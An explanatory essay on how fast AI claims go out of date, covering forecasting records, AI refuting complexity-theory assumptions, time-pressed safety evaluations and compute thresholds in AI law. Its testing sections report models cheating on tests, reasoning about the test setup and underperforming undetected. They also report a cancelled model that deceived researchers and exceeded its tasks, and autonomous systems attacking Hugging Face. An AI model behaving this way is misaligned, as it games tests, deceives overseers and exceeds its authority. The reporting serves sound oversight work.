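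In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains about the November revisions and asks why people needed METR to confirm how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were moving when both companies had already described it. People had a fairly good reason to wait for METR, since Anthropic's earlier evidence relied partly on small staff surveys.

The August forecast is a clearer problem for Lifland and colleagues than the number of revisions. They became more confident shortly before METR reported a result they had given less than a 4% chance. Either their range was too narrow or METR's estimate is too high, and a forecaster surprised by a measurement should consider both. But readers can see the mismatch only because the group had published its probabilities. They could not have checked a commentator's claim in August that AI was "moving fast" in the same way.

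Some forecasters admit that their views are unsettled. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, a participant compared their own views with those of two colleagues, then withdrew part of the comparison after looking at the numbers again. The participant admitted that their own views were not very stable on reflection. A precise date from a forecaster like this is best read as the middle of a wide range.

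### How a field lost one of its basic assumptions

AI overturned assumptions that specialists in theoretical computer science had relied on for decades. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all.

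Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. It holds that there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least

2^(c × n)

steps on the hardest puzzles. If c were 0.1, for example, ten extra variables would still double the work. A stronger version, SETH, adds that when the conditions are allowed to be longer, eventually almost nothing beats trying every choice.

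Researchers assumed ETH because they had very few ways to prove that a problem is hard. They could, however, prove that one problem is hard if another is. One example is finding a clique, a group of people in a network who all know each other. Researchers showed how to turn a 3-SAT puzzle into a clique problem without making it much larger. A fast way to find cliques would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which ETH ruled out. Researchers proved many results this way.

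In October 2026 AI found a faster algorithm, the 3-SAT result mentioned earlier. Anthropic's internal model found the core of its version on 16 October with no human input, and OpenAI announced its own on 26 October. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, explains the OpenAI result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a smaller factor, the running time is

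2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where O hides a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c can keep up with it as puzzles get larger. That refutes ETH, and SETH with it.

| Claim | Position since October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding cliques takes exponential time | No longer supported by ETH, but may still be true |
| Finding a clique of k people takes about as long as checking every group of k | No longer supported by ETH, but may still be true |
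| Counting the edits between two texts takes roughly quadratic time | No longer supported by SETH, but may still be true |
| "If ETH is true, then cliques are hard to find" | Still a valid proof, but no longer useful for showing that cliques are hard |
| The best known algorithms for Subset Sum and the Travelling Salesman problem | Unchanged |
| P versus NP, the question whether all such puzzles have fast algorithms | Still open |

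The refutation makes no difference to today's software. If the hidden constant were 1 and logarithms were to base 2, the new exponent would be as large as the old one for 65,536 variables. It would take 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷, for the new exponent to be half the old one. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use.

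Two similar assumptions turned out to be false in the same month. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Specialists believed that no algorithm could improve on n² steps by even a small power of n. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) sets out an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, the saving is less than 2%, ignoring constant factors, so "roughly n² steps" is still a good rule of thumb for programmers.

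### Why specialists had believed it

Gasarch had written down the reasons for these beliefs about two years earlier, and published the note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The reasons for believing ETH and 3SUM were little more than that many people had looked for faster algorithms without finding one, and that Gasarch thought none existed. Gasarch acknowledged that the failed searches were not mathematical evidence. The belief that P and NP differ had further support, because a fast algorithm for one of these puzzles would give fast algorithms for all the problems in NP.

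When many people have tried and failed to solve a problem, their failure is evidence about what those people can do. It became much weaker evidence about what can be solved once a different kind of searcher arrived. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove SETH and similar assumptions in the near future, which was a good forecast for ten years.

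Gasarch's forecasts for another famous problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, show how hard it was to predict when a proof would come. In 2006 Gasarch expected one by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 Gasarch correctly predicted 2026. In January 2026 Gasarch expected to wait another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released a proof that October. Gasarch (2026) recounts these forecasts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* and claims little credit for the correct one.

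Trend lines beat most forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but they fail when the way people make progress changes. They would not have helped with matrix multiplication, where researchers try to lower the exponent in the number of steps required. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) lists the records. From 1990 to August 2026, the best exponent fell from about 2.376 to 2.371. Two months later, OpenAI's manuscripts lowered it to 2.25, more than twenty times the improvement over the previous 36 years.

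### What stays true

It is partly true that claims about what AI can do now expire quickly, while claims about mechanisms, institutions and study design last. The proof linking 3-SAT to cliques, a claim about a mechanism, is still valid, but people no longer believe that nobody could find a faster algorithm.

Some claims about how AI works are really observations of what systems could not yet do. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at learning simple arithmetic, and that an AI able to fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off. Less than five years later AI was finding the proofs itself, as Fortnow now acknowledges. His remark about arithmetic sounded like an insight into how machine learning works, but it went out of date like other claims about what AI can't do.

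Expert knowledge of study design and institutions can also go out of date. METR found that its study design no longer worked when it tried to repeat its 2025 trial and too many developers refused to join. Journals and conferences could no longer treat elaborate writing as a sign of good work once authors began using chatbots.

The support for a claim is therefore a better guide to whether it will hold up than its subject is. A proof stays valid no matter who reads it. A pattern that researchers have measured repeatedly, with different models and people, will probably outlast the next model release. A claim that something can't be done, based only on nobody having done it, is only as strong as the latest serious attempt. These are a few selected cases, so they can't show how often each kind of claim fails.

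Many expert statements mix well-supported claims with forecasts. On 4 November Fortnow wrote that P versus NP needs new techniques and that AI won't come up with them on its own. The first claim has lasting support, because mathematicians have proved that some familiar techniques can't settle the question. The second is a forecast about AI's ability. Fortnow repeated on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that nobody should expect AI to settle the question soon. Few people know the problem better, but that knowledge doesn't extend to what an unreleased model can do. On 1 September Fortnow and Gasarch had agreed that AI might not solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems for a while. OpenAI announced a solution to one a week later, according to Gasarch's *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026).

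### Insiders and outsiders

People inside AI companies learn about new results first. Anthropic's model found its ETH algorithm 11 days before the company published it, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 13 days before its release. During those days, some employees knew about advances in theoretical computer science that most professors in the field had not yet heard of.

People who work at AI companies also have interests that may affect what they say. Many own shares in their company, and promising rapid progress can attract investors and recruits. A company can also have a reason to understate progress. Anthropic, for example, has a reason to report a speed-up below its own warning threshold. Outsiders have interests too. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause, and a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 makes the case for a pause more urgent. Writers and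 podcasters gain attention from dramatic forecasts.

An expert's employer is a poor guide to their views. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, expects a long wait, while Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, expects a short one. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data. They still recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they study, because independent institutions can more easily publish unwelcome answers.

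Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction in a more precise, testable form and gave it about a 6% chance. Anthropic had better information than the outside researcher, and the disagreement will soon be settled. If the prediction fails, Anthropic's employees may still be the best source on what their newest model can do, since describing a model takes different skills from predicting the next one.

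It makes sense to ask insiders mainly for facts, such as which model did something and how much help it had, and to ask outsiders what those facts mean. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. METR's staff at Anthropic had some advantages of both groups, but Anthropic decided how much of their evidence the public could read.

### Questions to put to any expert

- **Which model do you mean?** Experts often say "AI" when they have tried only one product, just as many abstracts generalise from a single model.
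- **When did you last test it?** A confident answer from someone who last tried AI a year ago is a historical report.
- **What settings and tools did it have?** An expert who used a free chatbot without search may have tested something much weaker than a colleague did.
- **Did you see this yourself?** Ten experts who all cite METR's report have one source between them.
- **What exactly do you predict, and by when?** "Full automation" and "a superhuman AI researcher" can be many years apart.
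- **What would change your mind?** Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking long forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research.
- **What did you say a year ago?** An old forecast with a number in it is worth more than a good explanation after the event.
- **What do you gain if people believe you?** The answer doesn't make the claim false, but it helps to decide how much checking it needs.

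The reader who saw no great change at work could usefully answer several of these questions. If they had used Fable 5.2 with full access to their files in late November, their experience would be good evidence about one job with a current model. If they had used a free chatbot in the spring, Patel could reasonably ask them to try again. Neither experience would be much evidence about research inside Anthropic.

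## Testing a new model in the time available

Safety testers see a new model before the public does, but they usually have to reach a conclusion by the company's release date. They want to know whether the model could do serious harm, for example in a cyberattack, whether it stays within its instructions, and whether its safeguards work. The developer runs most of the tests and publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. Outside evaluators such as METR add their own tests.

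METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2026, is a useful case because METR described in detail what went wrong. A shortage of time causes different problems at each step of the process. The evaluators had to get access, choose tests, draw out the model's best performance, interpret the results and report them, and OpenAI then had to decide on the release.

### Getting access

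OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the saved copy it intended to release (METR, 2026). METR also received the model's raw written reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's harness, answers to a questionnaire, and a "railfree" version of the model without the usual restrictions.

Testers who get the final checkpoint have the model that will be released, but only a short time to test it before launch. An earlier checkpoint gives them more time, but training continues, so their results may not hold for the released model. Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. OpenAI has sometimes supplied both. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates.

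The time allowed for testing became a public issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of the months they once had. METR made a similar complaint about o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had less time with them than with the earlier o1 and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. These reports are now more than a year and a half old. In 2026 OpenAI slowed one release to allow more testing and agreed to let outside evaluators work on its premises, so any claim that testers get only days should include its date.

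Outside reports have also come out closer to a model's release. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's evaluation of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30 October 2024, four months after Anthropic released the model. METR published its GPT-5.6 Sol results on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI began a limited preview. Testers may have had less time with the newer models, but readers got an outside opinion while those models were still current.

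### Choosing tests that already exist

Once a model is released, it is too late to write a hard new test for it. Timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks would take the 3,200 hours mentioned earlier, or eight weeks of full-time work for ten specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's leading model for exactly that long, 56 days, before GPT-6 Astra replaced it. Writing and checking the tasks would take additional time.

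Evaluators can start building a test before the model exists, and they can use one test for several models. The main concern is then how long the test stays hard. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours when work begins on a set of tasks that take people up to 32 hours. If horizons double every four months and the test takes three months to build, evaluators have one month left before the best model succeeds at half of the longest tasks. If horizons double every seven months, they have four months left.

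In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave more weight to its own staff's judgement because some of its tests were close to saturation. Its risk report from the same month also relied on staff opinion, gathered in a small survey that METR (2026) criticised.

Collecting staff opinions of a model takes hardly any time, and people who have used it every day for weeks notice things that no test covers. But an outsider can rerun a test on the next model and compare the scores, which isn't possible with staff opinions.

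### Drawing out the best performance

A model that fails a task after two days of attempts might succeed after two weeks with better prompts and tools. A short test therefore gives only a lower limit on the model's ability, since success shows that the model can do the task, but failure may mean that the testers stopped too early. This is a problem for safety tests, because the company usually hopes to show that the model can't do something.

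METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test Claude Mythos Preview. More time would have allowed more attempts and better prompts, but it probably wouldn't have produced a more precise time horizon than "at least" 16 hours, because the model was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Rare misbehaviour needs many runs. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions on one long task in 200. The chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is

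1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ

If a model commits a violation in about one of every 200 runs, testers have a 39% chance of seeing it in 100 runs, so more often than not they will conclude that the model behaves well. With 1,000 runs, the chance is over 99%. Running many copies at once saves time if the company supplies enough computing power, but someone still has to check which odd-looking runs were real violations.

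OpenAI's partial answer is to replay real work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it ran the model through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks. Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Few outside evaluators could assemble a sample that large, let alone in a few weeks.

### Making sense of the results

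GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR the most trouble at this step because it cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in a test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
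|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not make fully automated AI research possible. This conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that the new model resembles its predecessors, and safety tests are largely meant to detect when a model differs from earlier ones.

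With more time, METR could presumably have repaired the faulty tasks and run them again. More time helps less if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on a test without being detected, but this was in artificial conditions where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Still, a low score on a dangerous ability is less reassuring than it was when models could not underperform undetected.

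### Reporting and deciding

Limited time also affects the written record. According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's results on a health benchmark on 22 September, 19 days after the release, because it had configured the test wrongly. On the same day it added results from updated versions of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Such corrections are good practice, but anyone who quoted the card before the correction may have quoted a wrong number. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI also warned that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the newest ones, because the tests and the grading change.

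An outside report may also need the company's permission. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

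The company then decides whether to release the model and under what conditions. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic evaluated the model repeatedly and then chose a safety level, which determines the safeguards it must have. A company that is unsure can choose stricter safeguards or release the model to a few users first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 began as a preview for a small group of partners at the US government's request. General release followed 13 days later. The preview exposed the model to real use while relatively few people could misuse it.

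### Risk reports and their coverage dates

Unlike a system card, which deals with one model, a risk report covers all of a company's most capable models up to a stated date, including ones it uses only internally. It argues that the danger from them is acceptable. The format is recent. Anthropic tried it out in October 2025, and *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the company's models as of that summer.

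METR has shifted towards this kind of work. It published nine reports on individual models or groups of models in 2025, but its list shows only two for 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Updates* lists four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that year. METR also ran its own exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a fixed four-week window, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

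A fixed date frees testers from the release calendar, but readers have to wait.

| Assessment | State of affairs covered | Outside findings published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Report of 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 days |
| METR's exercise with four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 19 May | 64 days |
| Anthropic's August report, misalignment | Models of 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 97 days |
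| Anthropic's August report, automated research | Models of 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days |

The shortest of these delays was 29 days, and even in that time the document under review went out of date. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version, although Anthropic had sent it a revised one on 3 March.

Anthropic's August report came out about a month after the date it covered, but most of the delay came later, while outsiders reviewed it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR's other review matters more for timing, because it dealt with Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare,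 but the outside opinion that the warning might already have been due became public after 16 weeks, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

The delay seems to matter less to people outside the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses two internal models that the August report covered. If a company assesses models that the public can't use yet, outsiders may still learn something about systems they haven't seen from a three-month-old report. The report is out of date mainly about what the company is using by then. A coverage date also makes the age of the evidence obvious, which most journal articles on AI don't do.

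### When testing held up a release

Despite the pressure to release, developers sometimes slow down to test a model further. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released the model 27 days later, to selected organisations before ordinary subscribers, and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

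OpenAI reportedly went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times for the same decision, so the story rests on two newspapers' reporting. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, so it stayed at the frontier despite the cancellation.

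These cases are good evidence that a bad result can change a company's plans, but weaker evidence that testing had enough time, because problems that a short test missed go unreported. Both times OpenAI's own staff found the trouble, and GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour seems to have been fairly blatant. METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, but said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

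Delaying a release also does not reduce the risk from a model already in use inside the company. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has since introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models that can block a model before its staff start to use it. For this kind of risk, that may matter more than delaying the public launch by another month.

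### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions of sensitive details.

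A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own agreed task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Of the four groups, Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms most fully. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check, starting in early December, of how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire, which studies what happens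 inside neural networks, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Limited to agreed areas | Limited; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Can the company redact? | Yes, sensitive details | Yes, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Staff remarks need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about internal-only models |
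| Can the evaluator disclose that limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks Altman's promise has not been met.

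### Does working inside fix the timing?

An outside assessment can be published quickly. METR's team finished its first stay at Anthropic on 29 October and published its assessment a week later. Its review of the July models came out the same day, 113 days after the date it covered. The review took longer because it had to start from a date Anthropic had chosen, whereas the assessment described what METR had just seen. Both came out of the same visit, so access and skill don't explain the difference.

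Deep access can also make a short visit productive. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in an exercise published in March 2026. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with results in October. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. An evaluator with only ordinary access to the finished model could not have tested these systems.

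OpenAI's pilots are less promising on speed. Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January 2027. If OpenAI keeps to its recent gaps of 56 to 75 days between leading models, the next will arrive between 12 and 31 January, before or soon after Transluce has had time to write anything. OpenAI could release one or two leading models during Apollo Research's four months. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so its most forward-looking work can't give the public an early warning.

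OpenAI's board safety committee will get Transluce's unredacted findings. At Anthropic, METR saw the evidence that the company redacted from the published report. In both cases, a few more people see the evidence while it is current, and everyone else gets their conclusions. This is a real improvement on relying on the company alone, but so far it has changed who sees the evidence more than when the public gets it. The exception is METR's work at Anthropic, where the conclusions were published quickly but without most of the supporting evidence.

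More access doesn't give evaluators better methods. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "verifying" safety is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. If that is right, the evidence needs to be public so that other researchers can debate what it means and improve the tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

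Evaluators could do much of this without waiting for new terms. They could write the next set of hard tasks while the current one still works, and agree with the company beforehand which results would delay a release. On launch day they could publish a single page listing the exact version tested, the dates of access, the tests already close to saturation, and the questions they didn't have time to examine. Readers would then know how far to trust the launch-day verdict until a fuller report could follow weeks later.

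## Writing rules that survive new models

Evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy before the next model arrives, but legislators can't revise a law that often, so they have to write laws that will work for models that don't exist yet.

The legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues called this the pacing problem in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant saw two causes: many laws assume technology will stay roughly as it is, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at updating them. The EU's AI Act had the first problem before it was finished. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans. ChatGPT had no single intended use, so negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models.

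### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads and could not foresee how cars would affect cities and the air.

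Collingridge recommended keeping control by making decisions that are easy to monitor and reverse, so that a society can notice when it has guessed wrong and change course.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that policymakers now face and calls it the evidence dilemma. Acting on weak evidence may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. In Collingridge's dilemma only the technology becomes hard to change, but here a bad rule can too. Waiting may not produce the evidence, because companies keep much of it to themselves and pre-release tests often fail to predict how a model behaves in use.

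The same team published its first yearly report in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and their importance was unclear. By October, every major general-purpose model was trained to reason in this way, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two interim updates, Bengio writes that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the updates to 15 October and 25 November. They could appear faster because the first covered only capabilities and the second only ways of managing risk.

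The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on 1 July 2026. It found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them, but called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommended no particular laws, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. It described responses including tests in which models carry out tasks instead of answering fixed questions, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, sounded more worried in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

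The UN report also went out of date quickly. It gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, but Fable 5.2 scored far higher four months later, although with tools. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish short briefs on fast-moving issues between its annual reports, much as Bengio's team did.

### Training compute as a dividing line

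A law on the most powerful AI models has to define which models it covers. The EU, California and New York all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027.

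For an ordinary language model, a developer can estimate the compute of pretraining with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the network afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It falls under the EU's presumption but not California's definition.

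The same number of operations buys more ability each year, because researchers find better training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. If an ability first needs C₀ operations and efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, then after t years the ability needs

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

The rate is uncertain, so the table also shows a slower one.

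| | Efficiency rises threefold a year | Efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed at the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time until the ability falls below the EU's line | 25 months | 15 months |

Even at the slower rate, if a model with a given ability only just reached California's threshold one year, a model with the same ability could stay well below it the next.

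Something like this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. On a literal reading, California law does not count such a model as a "frontier model", so the company does not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the legislature presumably did not mean to make that voluntary. The EU's lower threshold may still cover these models, since Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 they were.

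Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve results by letting a model use more compute while it answers. Two copies of the same model, with identical training compute, can therefore achieve very different results.

### Why legislators still use it

Compute has an advantage over tests of ability because a developer knows approximately how much a model will use before training starts. A regulator can then hear about the model months before anyone could test it. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold. A model also can't make its training compute look smaller, whereas it might deliberately do badly on a test.

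Outsiders have a harder time than the company checking how much compute a model used. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. Reinforcement learning makes the count even harder, because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks. Regulators therefore need access to the company's records to apply a compute threshold without relying on the company's word.

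The EU's line is only a presumption, so individual mistakes can be corrected in both directions. A developer can argue that a model above the line is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria for designation, which include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles.

Legislators can also move the threshold, but they first have to decide what it is for, because the same data can support good arguments for raising or lowering it. If they want to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to catch only the few leading models, it may have to rise as companies buy more chips.

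### Alternatives and how they fail

| Kind of rule | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Tests that still separate the best models | The tests saturate, or a model hides an ability |
| Delegated update | A regulator with technical staff | The regulator leaves an outdated number in place |
| Duties on companies | A measure of size, such as revenue | A small company builds a dangerous model |
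| Expiry date | A legislature that returns to the subject in time | A useful rule lapses, or a bad one is renewed out of habit |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Companies that notice incidents and report them | Nobody notices, or the report comes after the harm |

A capability trigger is closest to what legislators care about, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to use benchmarks alongside compute. But scores are awkward to write into a law. Epoch AI has already changed the scale of its capability index, so a statute that named a score would have needed amending even though no model had changed. Companies do restrict models that pass their own risk thresholds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that they define these thresholds themselves, with no standard tests or outside verification. (Anthropic has proposed capability measures too, as a basis for coordinating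 the pace of development.)

Delegated updates let a regulator change a detail without passing a new law. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it improves by a factor of about 1.6 in three months, so the procedure is fast enough. Starting the procedure seems to be harder, since the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the 10^25 threshold that negotiators agreed in 2023. The Commission may have had good reasons to keep it, but regulators also need technical staff who can judge whether to change it, and the UN panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack them.

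California gives its regulator less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

A law could instead lower its threshold automatically with the formula above. That would avoid the delay, but any error in the assumed growth rate would compound each year. If legislators assumed sixfold annual growth and the true rate was threefold, the threshold would be four times too low after two years and would cover weaker models than they intended.

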